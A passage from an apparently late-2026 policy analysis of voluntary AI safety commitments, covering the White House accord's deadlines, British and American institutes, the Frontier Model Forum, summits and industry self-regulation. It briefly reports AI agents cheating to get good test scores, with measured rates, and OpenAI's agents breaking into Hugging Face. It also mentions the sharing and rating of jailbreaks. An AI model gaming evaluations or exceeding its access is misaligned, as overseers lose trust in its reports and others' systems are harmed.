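Eleven of the sixteen companies that had signed the earlier pledges by July 2024 did not sign the accord. Some of them, like Adobe, have little reason to sign a document on frontier models. The absence of Amazon and Microsoft is more striking, because they train their own models and were among the first seven companies to sign the pledges in 2023. According to the Hindustan Times, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the White House meeting but did not sign. Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and two executives from Palantir, another 2023 signatory, also attended without signing.

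It is unclear why Nadella and Bezos did not join the accord. They did not withdraw from any commitment, and Microsoft and Amazon remain bound by what they signed in Seoul and Brussels. Their absence still matters because the accord is meant for companies "training and deploying frontier models", and both companies sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. Crowell & Moring also doubts whether the much larger group of companies that deploy AI will adopt an accord that six developers signed.

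The signatories changed between 2023 and 2026, which makes it harder to treat the two sets of promises as one continuous commitment. Each president invited companies to make new promises, and each company could decide again whether to take part. A law would have applied to Microsoft under both presidents without Nadella having to sign anything.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. Trump assigned the follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group he announced on 4 October. Its four leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, which puts its deadline in mid-February 2027. The group also commissioned a study of AI risks from the council of advisers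 that Sacks sits on.

The Super Intelligence Force began by telling AI companies to report their own incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But by early November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor whether companies were following the accord.

On 3 December, members of the force and the six signatories met and set dates for the first time. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, now represented it. The wording of the White House statement, quoted in a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026), varies from item to item.

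| What the companies said they would do | Date | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Agreed, but only to announce the process |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" |
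| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" |

The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. Like some other reports, it describes the board committee meeting as compulsory, but the White House calls it a goal. The committee, which is meant to hold executives to account, therefore has the loosest deadline.

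Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is fair, because a deadline makes it possible to say that a company is late. A company that still has no auditor in January will have missed a public deadline, whereas in October it could say that it was still looking for one.

A company that hires an auditor on 31 December has met its deadline, even if the auditor does not finish any work until summer. There is no date for the first audit, and no promise to publish one. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves. Four weeks is little time to find a new auditor and agree terms, which favours evaluators that a company already works with. OpenAI had announced its programme with Apollo Research and three other groups in November, and could probably point to that.

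The deadlines should matter more for companies with weaker safety practices. xAI received an F in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, so an internal team that can check controls and get them fixed might change a lot there. Such a team would be a modest addition at Anthropic or OpenAI, which already had staff doing similar work.

The accord does not state what happens to a company that misses a date, and it gives the government no power to punish a company for having no auditor. But the FTC can act against deceptive statements to consumers, so a company that falsely told customers it had an auditor could be in legal trouble. The FTC is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, though it might not bring such a case against a partner in the president's own accord.

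Leadership changes at the companies can also test the accord. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, six weeks after signing, and that the board reinstated him eleven days later after Trump lobbied the directors. Nvidia attended the December meeting as a signatory, and there is no sign that it would have withdrawn under someone else. But the accord had no clause requiring a successor to treat Huang's signature as binding.

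### Britain's institute after a change of party

A Conservative government announced Britain's AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. After Labour won the July 2024 election, the new government kept the institute, its technical staff and its work testing companies' models.

In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study crimes that AI makes easier, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

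Four months later, Lutnick made a similar change in Washington. Both governments dropped the word "safety" and put security first. One government was on the left and the other on the right, so a new party in power can't be the whole explanation. Labour may have wanted to stay on good terms with a new American administration that disliked talk of AI safety, but work on crime and national security was also easier to defend to British voters than research on more speculative dangers.

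Afterwards, the two bodies differed mainly in funding and stability of leadership. The British institute kept a large budget. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's funding according to the Associated Press, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. A well-funded institute can recruit specialists and promise them several years of work. The American centre has also lost two directors in four months, which makes hiring harder.

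British law does not protect the institute either. It is part of a government department, and a minister could rename it again or close it. The commitment to test models survived the election. Labour's manifesto had also promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the time it renamed the institute.

### Staff, money and statute

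In both countries, working arrangements between officials and companies outlasted orders and statements of policy. Test methods and personal contacts are useful to whoever is in office, and an incoming minister has little to gain by discarding them. But either side can let a voluntary agreement lapse, and the accord may give American companies a reason to do so. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press article what role government testing has if companies are also urged to hire their own evaluators. A company might reasonably decide that it needs only one set of outside testers and choose the ones it hires itself.

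Congress could make the American centre more secure by giving it a basis in law. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would do this and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress had provided for 2026. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on the number of technical experts it could hire.

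A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or rename, but it would not guarantee funding, because Congress still has to approve spending each year. It also would not determine what the centre published unless it required reports. Trump's order on terminology is a small example of what a statute can and cannot protect. It replaces "artificial intelligence" in letters, announcements and "non-statutory documents", but the definition Congress wrote into federal law stays the same until Congress changes it.

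Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with Obernolte. Her new version would require more incident reporting, add audits for recursive self-improvement, and override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. An earlier draft framework by the two would have overridden many state AI laws, so a federal bill could either protect or remove the duties that California, New York and Illinois have created.

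Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and he could veto such a bill. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House, or slightly fewer if they win more House seats.

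## Standing bodies, temporary gatherings and changes of membership

The institutes in London and Washington kept testing models after a change of government, although ministers renamed both. This fits the idea that lasting organisations are better than one-off events at maintaining commitments. Companies provide another test, because six leading developers belong to a permanent association but made many of their promises at summits that lasted a few days.

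### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they signed the White House commitments. The launch met one of those commitments, which was to set up or join a body for sharing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the same six members and a board with one person from each. Most board members work on policy, public affairs or responsible AI, and none has a title in safety research. The Forum's income was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than a third of what the American government's testing centre receives. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, the money comes from members' fees and it does not lobby. It does send written comments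 to government agencies, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

The Forum's main output is guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports, all listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. The technical reports cover topics such as setting thresholds, testing for dangerous capabilities and using outside assessors.

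In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate the models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and that this had helped them improve their protections. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much members shared. The founders had also wanted the channel to include governments and other interested groups. Two and a half years later it served only members, though the Forum planned a trial with other frontier developers.

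The clearest case of the Forum rescuing a promise is the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants that its founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The non-profit Meridian Institute ran the fund, but announced its own closure in June 2025. The Forum, which unlike a summit has staff to do such work, took over the fund and awarded another $5.2 million that November.

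### Whether membership improves conduct

When Wang and colleagues scored signatories on the White House commitments, Forum members averaged 74% and the others 41%. Membership may have improved members' conduct, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

Part of the gap arises because the scoring rewarded membership directly. The researchers gave one of the 30 points for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and they awarded it mostly for Forum membership. Removing that point from every company's score narrows the gap only slightly, from about 34 percentage points to 32.

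Size, measured by wealth, doesn't explain much either. Apple scored 13% and Nvidia 50%, while Anthropic, then a much smaller company, scored 80%. Being close to the frontier matters more. All six members train leading models, so promises about protecting weights and red-teaming fit their business better than Adobe's or Salesforce's.

Inflection, the one early signatory outside the Forum, scored only 37%, but that does not rule out early signing as an explanation for higher scores. Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the study's cut-off date, so the study scored a much-changed company.

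The remaining explanation is selection, meaning that the Forum admits companies that already do what the study measured. According to its *Membership* page, applicants must publish guidelines for assessing and reducing risk, show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and support outside evaluations. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum said they had been required to demonstrate a record of building safeguards into development. Wang and colleagues counted only published evidence, so a body that requires its members to publish would score well even if it never changed their behaviour.

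The Forum's help could still explain part of the gap, but most of it came after the end of 2024, when the study's evidence stops. By then the Forum had published eight briefs, while its technical reports and information-sharing agreement all date from 2025 or later. One of the briefs covered basic security practices, yet Meta still scored zero for protecting model weights five months after the brief was published. Meta may have kept its security arrangements private.

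The Seoul pledge allows a test of whether membership matters that depends less on the wording of company documents. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had no framework when they signed, and all three published one by about the deadline. Of the thirteen non-members that also had no framework, only four published one, including xAI with its draft. If membership made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance that all three members were among the seven publishers. This suggests that membership may matter, but the three members were also among the richest signatories and had the most to lose from missing a public deadline.

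Members also differ greatly. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for voluntary government review, which OpenAI and Google already did. In December the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat to get a good score. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for a model from xAI, which is not known to have joined the Forum, and 62.8% for a model from Google, which helped found it. The comparison is rough because the Google model was from its smaller Flash line, and no member had promised a particular cheating rate. But the tests are independent evidence of conduct, and the results do not split by Forum membership.

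Better data could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could score the same 30 items at several dates, using the dates on company documents, and check whether Amazon and Meta improved more after joining than companies that never joined did over the same period. If, for example, Amazon had risen from 45% to 67% during 2024 while IBM rose from 40% to 53%, the Forum's apparent effect would be 22 points minus 13, or 9 points. Knowing which companies had applied and been refused would also help, since they wanted to join but did not get the Forum's help. Because only two companies joined after the launch, even good data would give an uncertain answer.

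### What happened in the chemical industry

Economists and management scholars have studied this problem for much longer in the chemical industry. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Canadian producers responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept its principles and follow codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and accidents.

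In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry association's self-regulation programme. American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belonged to the association. Researchers on AI lack equivalent data. King and Lenox weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry, from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The association had no effective way to punish members that ignored its codes, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without following them.

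A later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), accounted more carefully for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. But their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that members had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents.

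One plausible reason the programme worked for accidents but failed for pollution is that an explosion at one plant hurts every company in the industry, as Bhopal did, so members have reason to help each other prevent it. Routine emissions mostly hurt people living nearby. The AI equivalent would be a Forum that is good at warning members about jailbreaks but weak at holding any of them to a promise to stop development.

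In 2002 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Before that, companies had largely assessed their own progress. Certification made it harder to sign the codes and ignore them, but an auditor could still approve the management system of a plant whose emissions were rising. The effect on pollution is difficult to isolate because all members had to certify during the same few years, and any company that disliked the rule could leave.

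AI researchers may not get comparable data soon. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents whether or not they belong to the Forum, but the state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymised, so readers will not be able to separate members' incidents from those of non-members.

### The international network of institutes

Governments have their own standing network of AI safety institutes, which is looser than the Forum. They planned it in Seoul, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul text, while two signatories, Germany and Italy, were not initial members.

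The network's members had quite different powers. Araujo and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Office is a regulator as well as a testing body. Singapore had turned an existing research centre into its institute. A network like this can agree more easily on how to measure a danger than on what to do about it, and most of its work has been on measurement. In San Francisco, the members set out six principles for assessing risk, including transparency and reproducibility.

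The network's institutes have also run joint tests. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same openly available Meta model to see how much differences in method changed the results. In 2025 a larger group tested models in ten languages, and another exercise covered AI agents. The institutes can test open models without the developer's permission, but access to unreleased models depends on the agreements that individual institutes have with companies. The network can therefore improve the tests but can't ensure that a company submits to them.

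In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name dropped "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes, but it described the members' work fairly accurately. The bigger loss may be political, since a minister who wants to stop work on catastrophic risk now has one fewer public commitment to explain away.

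Anton Leicht foresaw much of this in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024). He argued that safety institutes were the main success of the previous two years because they built expertise without provoking the opposition that regulation did, and he expected their credibility to matter when the next chance for legislation came. He also warned that they were politically vulnerable, mostly because of the more controversial policies attached to them. This explanation fits the American institute better than the British one, which was renamed even though it enforced no AI law.

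### Four summits and four agendas

Summit hosts set the agenda, and each host since Bletchley has moved it further from severe risks.

| Summit | Host's theme | Who signed or declined | What became of earlier pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed the declaration | It was the first |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | China took part but did not join the ministers' statement | Hosts presented an interim version of the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley |
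| Paris, February 2025 | "Action", including investment, jobs and public-interest AI | The US and UK declined to sign. China and India signed | The companies' deadline fell, but no official review followed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact", including development and wider access | Nearly 90 countries and organisations signed, including the US, UK and China | No official review of the Seoul frameworks |

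France renamed the event the AI Action Summit months in advance, which Araujo and colleagues linked to its emphasis on innovation. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement because it found the text unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. The United States had nearly the opposite complaint, with Vice-President JD Vance warning the summit against excessive regulation. A text with more about severe risks might have won over Britain but further alienated the United States.

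The New Delhi declaration attracted far more support, including from both countries that had refused in Paris. It was voluntary and contained little that a government would find hard to accept. Developers there also made new promises to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, but neither promise concerned when to stop. That July, the Forum published a brief on multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks, which may be a sign that members were following up.

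Pledges fared worst when nobody was responsible for carrying them out. Governments had hoped to agree on shared risk thresholds by the Paris summit, but France did not take them up and the Paris statement contained none. This broke no rule, because no official had the job of producing them. The company frameworks fared better because they had a named author and a date, although it was left to METR and other outsiders to check which companies had published one.

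Governments have repeatedly kept their Bletchley pledge to commission a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. They chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and Britain's institute supplied a secretariat. His team published an interim version for Seoul, a full report before Paris and another before New Delhi. The work continued through changes of host, government and theme, which suggests that a temporary gathering can make a lasting promise if it gives someone the staff to carry it out. But agreeing to write a report is much easier than agreeing to limit a model, so this success doesn't show that a secretariat would have saved the thresholds.

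### Companies that joined late, emptied out or merged

New signatories don't necessarily strengthen a pledge. Of the four companies that joined the Seoul commitments late, only Magic and Nvidia had published a framework by December 2025. 01.AI had reportedly already moved away from training the largest models, so it may have had little to put in one. Nobody gave the newcomers a later deadline, so it is unclear when their frameworks became overdue.

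A safety commitment can stay with a company after the people who made it leave, as happened at Inflection. Mustafa Suleyman, who led Inflection when it signed the White House commitments, moved to Microsoft in March 2024 with his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff. Microsoft also paid to license Inflection's technology. Britain's competition regulator treated the deal as a merger and cleared it that September, but its review assessed competition and did not cover safety commitments.

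Inflection's new management signed the Seoul commitments in May, two months after the staff exodus. The company still had no published framework in December 2025, and its chief executive had said that it would stop competing to build next-generation models. The public probably lost little, because the staff happened to join Microsoft, which had signed both sets of promises and published a framework. If they had joined a company that had signed nothing, the pledge would have stopped covering their work without anyone breaking a promise.

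SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but Elon Musk, who already ran both companies, remained in charge. The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* names xAI as a signatory of the September accord, but SpaceX attended the December meeting in its place. Musk signed the accord after the merger, so the different names don't reflect a handover, but they do show that the White House expects SpaceX to answer for the accord.

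There is less evidence about xAI's older promises. The European Commission still listed xAI as a signatory of its code in September 2026, seven months after the merger, and the legal duties behind the code apply to whichever company provides the model. The Seoul pledge has no clause about successors, and SpaceX does not seem to have said publicly whether it considers itself bound by the pledge. The sensible test is whether SpaceX keeps xAI's framework up to date.

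### Safety staff who left

A company can also keep its name and owners while the people responsible for a promise leave. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is for an organisation to act on its values. Fifteen days later, Anthropic released a long rewrite of its safety policy that dropped its commitment to pause. Work on a rewrite of that length must have begun before he left, and he did not tie his resignation to it. The timing fits the prediction that promises weaken after departures, but his departure may have been a symptom of a change already under way.

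OpenAI is a better comparison because it has had turnover around two very different promises. After it dissolved its Superalignment team, nobody had the job of asking for the computing power that the company had promised. OpenAI has since closed two more teams that did related work. It closed the team on readiness for very advanced AI in October 2024 and the team on the company's mission in February 2026.

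OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has survived several changes of leadership. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other work in July 2024, and his successors also left the role. OpenAI advertised the job at the end of 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. Six months later, the company used the framework to give Astra the highest rating. The commitment passed to the new staff because it was in a document that named the ratings, the required safeguards and the group that advises on them.

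OpenAI still loosened the document despite the written records, publishing a weaker second version in April 2025 while the leadership of the work kept changing. Competition explains the change equally well, and Anthropic loosened its own framework under far steadier leadership. Two companies and a handful of departures are too few to show how much turnover contributed.

### Rules that members softened together

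Lasting membership might also help companies relax their promises together, and Forum members have twice done something that looks like this.

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all published frameworks with passages that made their safeguards or thresholds depend more on what competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum issued a brief on thresholds midway through this period. The same four companies later retreated from their commitments to pause, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had noted by the summer of 2026.

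No member had left the Forum, and none seems to have objected publicly to what the others were doing. One would expect this if members were softening their promises together, but also if four competitors faced the same pressure and read each other's published frameworks. xAI wrote a very loose halting clause without being a member. Minutes of the Forum's meetings might show whether members coordinated, but the Forum does not publish them.

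Competition law may unintentionally push the members in this direction. If rival companies agreed to delay their models, a regulator could treat the agreement as collusion, but each company can loosen its own voluntary policy without that risk. The Forum says it designed its information sharing to comply with antitrust law. Members can therefore safely exchange warnings, but they would need legal advice or a government's permission before agreeing to delay their models.

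The members have also worked together on what to tell outsiders. In March 2025 they published a preliminary scheme for deciding which results of biological safety tests to make public, which to share only with trusted experts and which to keep private. They had good reason to restrict some results, which could help an attacker. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that mechanisms for sharing information and reporting incidents should be "precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts and outcomes". Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A rule tied closely to harmful outcomes could miss such an incident, as California's law did. The Forum did not cause that gap, because California had passed its law the year before, but its members would benefit from similar wording elsewhere. Meserole (2026) told Congress that he had joined the Forum because the public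 and policymakers would need trusted channels for information from the industry, but a private channel between members does not meet that need.

Pressure from outside the group can weaken promises too. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse product for several months to work on safety and security. The Straits Times cites a New York Times report that he had sped up the launch because the start-up Instinct was becoming popular. Both accounts could be true if they describe different stages. Even if all six Forum members trusted each other, a newcomer that had made no promises could still give them a reason to hurry.

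The Frontier Model Forum's most recent project is a point in favour of stable groups. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common scale for how dangerous a jailbreak is, based on what it unlocks, how much it helps an attacker, and how easily someone could find and use it. Governments failed to produce a shared scale for severe risk between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the drafters of the European code dropped theirs. Representatives of five members endorsed the Forum's scale. Meta was not among them, though there is no sign that it has left the Forum. Outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026, but the Forum will decide which comments to accept in consultation with its members. Its announcement does not commit any company to publishing the ratings its own models receive.
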